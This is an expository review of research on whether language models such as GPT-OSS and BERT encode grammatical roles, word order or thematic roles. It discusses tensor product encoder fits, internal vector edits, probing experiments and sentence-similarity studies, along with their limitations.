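McCoy and colleagues edited the period vectors of two-clause sentences with four nouns, using constituent surgery to replace one noun's contribution with another's. They gave each edited vector to a decoder trained on real period vectors. In all seven models, the decoder produced the intended new sentence nearly as often as it reconstructed the original from an unedited vector. Replacing one word in a list of five worked about as well.

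The decoder's success means that the edited vector resembles a real vector for the new sentence in the ways the decoder relies on. It also shows that one noun's contribution can change without disturbing the other three, so the four nouns are not thoroughly mixed together.

But the decoder is not part of the language model, and it could depend on information at the full stop that the language model never uses. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their full-stop experiments and give it as one reason for turning to GPT-OSS's own behaviour.

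The decoder may also produce the correct word from a slightly misplaced vector, because it was trained on sentences from a known pattern and only has to choose among 80 nouns for each slot. High accuracy is good evidence that the edit moves the vector in the right direction, but it doesn't show that the edited vector exactly matches the real one.

This problem doesn't arise for the small networks that McCoy and colleagues trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. Each network has its own decoder, which learned the task together with the encoder. After a reversing network had encoded W, X, C, replacing the contribution of C in third place with that of D made its decoder output D, X, W. Such edits almost always worked.

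### Edits inside GPT-OSS

GPT-OSS has one vector for each token at each of the 25 layers that McCoy and colleagues analysed. Their TPEs assume that each vector encodes its own token and all the earlier ones. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at *poet* therefore encodes five token–role pairs, including one for *spy* whose role is "subject noun, as recorded at the object noun". Replacing *spy* with another noun means editing the vectors at *spy*, *helped*, the second *the* and *poet* in all 25 layers, which is 100 vectors, not counting those at the full stop.

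McCoy and colleagues made 31 kinds of edit across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. Some edits changed a filler, such as a number or a word, and others kept the filler but changed its role. On average, GPT-OSS gave the answer appropriate to the edited input 90.3% of the time.

| Edit | Task | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a number | Arithmetic | Filler | 0.978 |
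| Replace an element of a list | Code | Filler | 0.99 |
| Change which function the program calls | Code | Filler | 0.95 |
| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | Role | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one list to another | Code | Role | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Rewriting in the present tense | Role | 0.980 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Rewriting in the present tense | Role | 0.958 |
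| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Rewriting in the present tense | Role | 0.892 |

The adjective edit is closest to the SVO experiments. For the prompt "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the contribution of *polite* as an adjective of the object and added its contribution as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the prompt had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists", although its text had not changed.

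Some transformers add a position vector to each input token, so an edit to such a model might only change that built-in label. GPT-OSS has no such vectors and uses position only when it computes how strongly tokens attend to one another, so the information that the edits changed must have developed during training. That information could still be about word order rather than grammar, a possibility that McCoy and colleagues tested separately.

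They interpret the gap between 0.903 and 1 as a sign that GPT-OSS handles its internal symbols only approximately as a true symbol system would. Some of the gap may instead come from the model's usual mistakes, which could follow even an exactly right edit. GPT-OSS answered only 76% of the logic problems correctly without any edit.

### Changing a word and changing its role

McCoy and colleagues also repeated the edits while changing only the vector at the target token. Edits that changed a filler remained almost as accurate, but edits that changed a role became much less accurate. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at the word's own token but spreads information about structure across many tokens.

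Zhang and McCoy's patches replace *actor* with *linguist* at one token, which changes a word's identity but not the roles. Edits of this kind also work locally in GPT-OSS, so the success of these patches is little reason to expect that a single-token edit could exchange subject and object. The swap proposed above might well fail at the full stop and succeed only when the researcher edits several tokens at once.

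Researchers could test for systematic binding by combining surgery with withheld pairs. They would fit a TPE to sentences in which *professor* is never the subject, then use it to edit *professor* into the subject slot of a real vector. If the language model then treated the professor as the subject, the TPE must have derived the right vector from other combinations, and the model must have used it. McCoy and colleagues came close to this when they replaced all of GPT-OSS's input vectors with predictions that included withheld pairs. Editing a single pair would be a more specific test because everything else in the vectors would still come from the model.

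## Grammatical role against word order in varied sentences

Each grammatical role has a fixed position in simple SVO sentences, so a Tensor Product Encoder (TPE) with grammatical roles would make the same predictions as one with positional roles. McCoy and colleagues therefore left positional roles out of their tests on those sentences. To compare the two kinds of role, they needed sentences in which grammatical role and position do not always correspond, as with *spy* in this table.

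| Sentence | Grammatical role of *spy* | Thematic role | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the spy helped the poet | subject | agent | 2nd | 4th |
| the spy helped the poet after the doctor called the baker | subject | agent | 2nd | 10th |
| when the doctor called the baker, the spy helped the poet | subject | agent | 8th | 4th |
| the poet was helped by the spy | part of the *by*-phrase | agent | 7th | last |

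If a network binds words to grammatical roles, *spy* should make the same contribution to its vectors for the first three sentences. If it binds them to positions counted from both ends, the contribution should differ in all four. If it binds them to thematic roles, the contribution should be the same in all four.

### Position wins at the full stop

McCoy and colleagues generated their varied sentences from six patterns: a single active clause, two clauses joined by *and*, a clause embedded under a verb like *believed*, a passive, a main clause followed by a time clause, and a time clause followed by a main clause. Any noun could have an adjective. In the single active clauses and the passives, a noun could also have a relative clause, such as "who the tall doctor helped".

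They fitted TPEs to the period vectors of seven language models with three role schemes. The bag-of-words scheme gives every word the same role. The positional scheme, which they call bidirectional, counts a word's position from both ends, such as second from the left and fourth from the right. Earlier research found that people remember the positions of letters in spellings this way. The grammatical scheme defines a word's role by the chain of dependencies (links from each word to the word it depends on) between it and the main verb, such as "adjective of the subject of the time clause attached to the main verb".

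They again counted a TPE's prediction as successful if a decoder trained on real period vectors could recover the whole sentence from it. The positional scheme did well throughout, and much better than the grammatical scheme.

The decoders often did better with the positional predictions than with the vectors they had been trained on. At GPT-OSS's middle layer, they recovered 96% of sentences from the predictions but only 71% from the model's own vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the period vectors have a positional structure, which the model implements imperfectly and the TPE implements exactly. But the TPE also has the advantage of receiving the words of the sentence as input. If GPT-OSS's vector had lost an adjective, the TPE's prediction would still include it. The 96% therefore shows that the decoder can read a positional layout, but it doesn't show that the model stored 96% of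 the sentences intact.

A decoder that has to output words in order might favour a positional code. McCoy and colleagues checked this by training new decoders to output a parse of the sentence, either as nested phrases in brackets or as a list of dependencies. They gave these decoders the same TPE predictions, and position still fitted best. They conclude that period vectors mainly record word order. This result weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a decoder can work out the parse from word order.

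Scoring whole sentences is another reason to treat the size of the gap with caution, because it magnifies small differences in per-word accuracy. If errors were independent, a scheme with 95% accuracy per word would recover 54% of twelve-word sentences, while one with 99% accuracy would recover 89%.

The positional scheme also had more roles. By a count from the published grammar, the sentences are 5 to 19 words long, which makes 5 + 6 + … + 19 = 180 two-way positions. The grammar has only about 90 distinct grammatical slots. More roles mean more adjustable numbers, which can improve the fit but don't guarantee a better one. On lists of nouns, McCoy and colleagues also tried a scheme in which each word's role was the word before it. It had 301 roles and did much worse than the positional scheme, which had 12.

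The subject's distance from the start of the sentence also varies little across most patterns. In five of the six, the main subject is the second word, or the third if it has an adjective. In the sixth, an opening time clause moves it to between the eighth and eleventh word. Its distance from the end varies much more. The comparison covers every word in the sentence, so it gives evidence about how the vectors are organised in general, but only weak evidence about the subject's distance from the start. McCoy and colleagues didn't try thematic roles, so the passives can't show whether a scheme with agents and patients would have fitted better than the other two.

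### Grammar wins when GPT-OSS has a grammatical task

McCoy and colleagues found a different result when they studied GPT-OSS turning sentences into the passive, the present tense or questions. All three tasks depend on grammatical structure. To put "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective" into the present tense, the model has to write *recognizes*, because the subject is the singular *detective*, even though the plural *astronauts* is closer to the verb. To turn "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician" into a question, it has to move *would* to the front and leave *will* where it is.

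As in the test with withheld pairs, the researchers replaced the model's vectors for the sentence with TPE predictions. This time they compared five role schemes:

| Role scheme | What each token's vector is assumed to record |
|---|---|
| Bag of words | All the words so far, without roles |
| Position, own word only | The token's own word and its position |
| Position, all words so far | Every word so far, with its position relative to the start and to the current token |
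| Grammar, own word only | The token's own word and its grammatical role |
| Grammar, all words so far | Every word so far, with its own grammatical role and that of the current token |

The last scheme did best on all three tasks. (It also did best on arithmetic, logic and code, with roles suited to each domain.) The model's accuracy with these predictions was never more than 2.36 percentage points below its normal accuracy. This scheme beat the own-word schemes, which suggests that a token's vector also contains usable information about earlier words.

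On the grammar tasks, however, the positional scheme that included all the words so far was only slightly worse, and it had fewer roles (993 against 1,130 for passives and tense, and 1,038 against 1,283 for questions). McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that the extra roles could account for this small difference. They point out that the number of roles doesn't explain their results in general, since the task-specific scheme did better on the logic problems with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

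These sentences also can't separate the main subject from the agent or the first noun, because every input has an active main clause that begins with its subject. The passive appears only in the model's output. Relative clauses and prepositional phrases change the positions of the main verb and the object, so the comparison separates grammar from position mainly for those two.

### Edits that make the same move in different structures

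Because the two schemes fitted almost equally well, McCoy and colleagues looked for a more direct test. They designed pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions but change its grammatical role in different ways. In the present tense, one pair is:

| Sentence | Output before the edit | Intended output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase attached to the subject | The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
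| Phrase attached to the object | The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

In both sentences, *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth. In the first, it moves from a phrase attached to the subject to the object itself. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase attached to the object. The researchers used a TPE to derive an edit for each grammatical change, then applied both edits to both sentences. They reasoned that either edit should work on either sentence if GPT-OSS recorded only positions, but that each edit should work only on the sentence it was made for if GPT-OSS recorded grammatical roles.

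They repeated this with relative clauses instead of prepositional phrases and with adjectives moving earlier instead of later. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for sentences with the phrase or clause attached to the subject, and the second is for those with it attached to the object.

| Task | Structure | Adjective moves | Accuracy, matching edit | Accuracy, mismatched edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
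| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passive | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passive | Relative clause | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Present tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
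| Present tense | Relative clause | Later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Present tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

The matching edits worked 99% of the time on average. With prepositional phrases, the mismatched edits worked less than 2% of the time on average, which is hard to explain if the model encoded only word order. With relative clauses, they worked about 26% of the time on average, and more than half the time in two cases. They should have failed there too if the encoding were purely grammatical, so the representations probably contain some positional information. McCoy and colleagues claim only that position is not the whole explanation.

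The success of the matching edits is itself evidence against a purely positional code. Both edits in the pair about the dancer use the TPE's vector for *popular* as an adjective of the object. The first adds this vector to put *popular* in eighth place, and the second subtracts it to remove *popular* from fifth place. A purely positional code would require a different vector for each edit, and a single vector could hardly work in both places unless the model represented them as the same role.

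The edits that moved whole modifiers from the object to the subject also fit this interpretation. They worked about 89% to 98% of the time. Moving a phrase or clause requires changing the roles of several words at once. When the researchers moved a relative clause in the present-tense task, a verb in the output sometimes had to change from singular to plural. GPT-OSS made this change even though the written prompt stayed the same, so the edit affected which noun the verb agreed with as well as where the words appeared.

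These edits show that GPT-OSS distinguishes a word that modifies the subject from one that modifies the object, which requires some record of the two parts of the sentence. But none of them swaps the subject and the object. An edit that turned "The dancer recognizes the librarian" into "The librarian recognizes the dancer" would test the roles of the nouns themselves.

### Why the two experiments disagree

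The choice of model can't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS was also one of the seven models in the full-stop experiment. The experiments differ in which tokens the researchers examined, which roles they compared and what the model was doing.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the full stop may be an unusual token. Its vector could hold a mostly sequential record of the sentence, while the vectors at the words carry the grammatical structure. This would reconcile their result with earlier research that found extensive syntactic information in language models. It also fits evidence from single-token edits that GPT-OSS spreads structural information over many tokens.

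The task is an equally plausible explanation. In the full-stop experiment, the models only read the sentences, whereas GPT-OSS had to transform them. McCoy and colleagues found that the task a small network performs can affect the code it uses. In recurrent networks trained to reverse lists, positions counted from the right fitted nearly as well as two-way positions, while positions counted from the left fitted poorly. For copying, counting from the left generally worked better. For sorting letters alphabetically, where the original order didn't matter, even the bag-of-words scheme fitted reasonably well.

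The comparison with language models is loose, because each small network learned a single task from scratch, while a prompt doesn't change a language model's weights. The decoders that produced parses don't answer the question either, because producing parses changed the decoder's task but not what the language model was doing when it computed the period vectors.

The role schemes could also explain part of the difference. In both experiments, the scheme with more roles fit better, if the counts of about 180 positions and 90 grammatical slots are roughly right. A TPE can also succeed with a scheme that contains more information than the network stores. For example, two-way positions would perfectly fit a network that counted positions only from the left, because the TPE could ignore the count from the right. McCoy and colleagues note this limitation and say they wanted to show that some TPE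 fits, not to identify the exact roles. Their adjective edits are better evidence for grammatical roles than the small difference in fit, because a larger number of roles wouldn't explain why a mismatched edit fails.

A researcher could separate the effect of the token from that of the task by varying one at a time. They could fit both schemes to the vector at the full stop while GPT-OSS rewrites a sentence in the passive, and to the vectors at the nouns while it only reads. If grammatical role fit better than word order in the first test, the task would matter, and if it did in the second, the choice of token would matter.

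### When a noun is an unlikely subject

*When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald, 2022) studied two earlier language models, BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). It also found that grammatical information depends on where in the model one looks and on whether the words alone reveal the answer. In most natural sentences, such as "the chef chopped the onion", a probe could do well just by learning that chefs are likely subjects and onions are likely objects.

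The researchers trained a small neural-network probe for each layer to tell subjects from objects. The training data contained 864 nouns of each kind, taken from natural sentences with hand-checked grammatical labels. The researchers then divided the test nouns by whether a probe could predict the role from the word alone, before the model had processed the sentence.

The probes were accurate at every layer for nouns in their expected roles, but became accurate only after the middle layers for nouns in unexpected roles. Expected roles are so common that the average accuracy over all nouns was high at every layer, which hid this difference. Anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the earliest layers already encoded grammatical role.

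In a second test, the researchers swapped the subject and object of natural sentences, producing sentences like "the onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so a probe can't classify both correctly from the words alone. Probes on the higher layers classified both versions with high accuracy. *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions* (2023) later reused 486 of these sentences in both versions, comparing the nouns in a space of interpretable meaning features instead of training another subject–object probe.

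The swap shows that the vectors reflect word order, but they might encode only that *onion* comes early. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and retrained their probes. On nouns in unexpected roles, the new probes did little better than chance, so a noun's approximate position was not enough to identify its role.

This control works better for long sentences than for short ones. In "the onion chopped the chef", the nouns are three places apart, and moving each by at most two places can produce "the chopped chef onion the". This reverses the noun order that the scrambling was meant to preserve. Such reversals are less likely in longer sentences, where the subject and object are usually further apart.

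The study therefore separates the actual subject from the likely subject very well and gives some evidence against a simple first-noun rule. It does little to separate subject from agent, because swapping the nouns makes the onion both the grammatical subject and the one doing the chopping. Passives would separate the two, but they rarely have a direct object to compare.

A model may also encode a role without making much use of it. *What BERT is not* (2019) tested BERT on pairs of sentences with the nouns' roles reversed, which changed the best-fitting verb. The smaller version of BERT ranked the expected verb first in only 13 of 88 sentences (14.8%), and in 11 (12.5%) when a generic word replaced either the subject or the object. Its verb predictions depended little on having both nouns in place. BERT is old and small by current standards, so the result says little about current models,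 but it is a reason to test behaviour separately from probes.

### Who did what to whom

Denning and colleagues found that syntax affects the similarity of sentence vectors more than thematic roles do. For the experiment, they wrote 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" and made several variants of each. The two most important were the passive, "the author was saved by the lawyer", which keeps the same agent and patient, and the swap, "the author saved the lawyer", which reverses them.

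The researchers compared vectors from BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an eight-billion-parameter model. For BERT, they used the vector at a special token that summarizes the sentence, and for the other models, the vector at the full stop. They measured similarity by the angle between two vectors, after rescaling the entries so that a few very large ones couldn't dominate. In all four models, the swap was closer to the original than the passive was.

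People showed the opposite pattern. The researchers asked 120 participants to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. On average, participants rated the passive and a near-synonymous active sentence, "the attorney rescued the writer", as equally similar to the original. They rated the swap as no more similar to the original than a sentence with different words, a different structure and the roles reversed.

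Codes without any grammar would also place the swap closer to the original than the passive, so the experiment doesn't show that the models store grammatical roles. The swap contains the same words as the original, so a bag-of-words code would represent the two identically, while the passive adds *was* and *by*. Under a code based on position from the left, the swap shares three word–position pairs with the original (*the* in first place, *saved* in third and *the* in fourth), and the passive shares only the first. The result is good evidence that agents and patients don't dominate the vectors, but it doesn't distinguish between words, positions and grammatical roles. It is consistent with McCoy and colleagues' finding that order is more prominent than syntax at the full stop.

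A role could still occupy a small part of the vector. To look for it, Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, such as "the man gave the woman the milk" and "it was the woman who was given the milk by the man". The sentences had 12 different structures, including passives and ones that begin with "it was". This variety prevents shortcuts such as checking for *by* and then comparing the order of the nouns.

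They trained linear classifiers on the difference between two sentences' vectors to decide whether the sentences had the same agent and recipient or had them reversed. Each classifier was trained on ten of the structures and tested on the other two, for all 66 possible splits. They found little evidence of thematic roles in any part of the vectors. This design separates the agent from both the subject and the first noun, so it is the strictest of the tests with passives.

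It may also have been too strict. Suppose that one entry in the vector is +1 when the man is the agent and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's entry from another's gives 0 if the agent is the same and +2 or −2 if it is different. A linear classifier has only one cutoff, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. At best, it would be right for three pairs out of four, even though the vector recorded the agent perfectly. This problem arises if the researchers subtracted the vectors in both orders, but not if they always subtracted the sentence with the woman as agent from the one with the man as agent.

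The role probes of Dawlah and colleagues were almost always right, but they had the simpler task of classifying a single noun instead of comparing two whole sentences. The study also used different models and sentences. Together, the studies suggest that language models represent agents and patients but that these roles have little influence on the overall similarity of sentence vectors.

Denning and colleagues did find thematic roles in some of BERT's attention heads, using the heads' weights between the nouns and the verb. They could run this analysis only on BERT, the one model of the four in which a word can attend to words on both sides. In the other three, a word can't attend to later words, so some of the necessary weights don't exist.

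Evidence that a component responds to a role also needs checking against the model's behaviour. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that respond selectively to thematic roles in language models with 0.4 million to 57 million parameters. Switching off the neurons associated with agents harmed the smaller models but improved the performance of the larger ones. A neuron can therefore respond reliably to agents without helping the model, and findings about a role in one model may not hold in a larger one.

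Passives can also be used to test whether a model connects the object of an active sentence with the subject of its passive counterpart. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) reviews this research. In one 2023 study, BERT-family models were given active sentences containing an invented verb and nouns that were equally plausible as subject and object. The models didn't extend what they had learned to the corresponding passives. This generalization should be easier for a model that represents the event in terms of agent and patient than for one that relies on word order.

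The same review describes a Korean version of GPT-2 that identified the first noun's thematic role well only under some conditions. It appeared to combine two rules of thumb, that the first noun is the agent and that the noun with the nominative marker, the ending Korean uses for subjects, is the agent. Korean is useful here because its case markers let researchers reorder the nouns without changing which one is the subject. In English, reordering them usually requires a different construction, which makes the sentence longer.

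### Evidence from the brain

Denning and colleagues chose thematic roles as a test for language models partly because of brain studies. They cite imaging research from 2021 in which working out who did what to whom engaged the core language network, a set of regions that respond selectively to language. It also engaged other regions, depending on what else the participants had to do. Other studies they cite suggest that people can use thematic roles, or lose the ability to use them, separately from syntax.

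Findings of this kind show which regions are involved but not how they encode the information. A region could respond to every sentence about an event without distinguishing the agent from the subject or the first noun. To separate these three, researchers would have to compare activity patterns across sentences like those in the first table above, where *spy* remains the agent while its grammatical role and position change.

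McCoy and colleagues propose fitting TPEs to brain recordings, which would allow this comparison if the role schemes included thematic roles. They are optimistic because language models already predict brain responses well and TPEs fit language models well. They point out that the two lines of research used different sentences, so neither shows that a TPE would fit the brain's responses to the same sentences.
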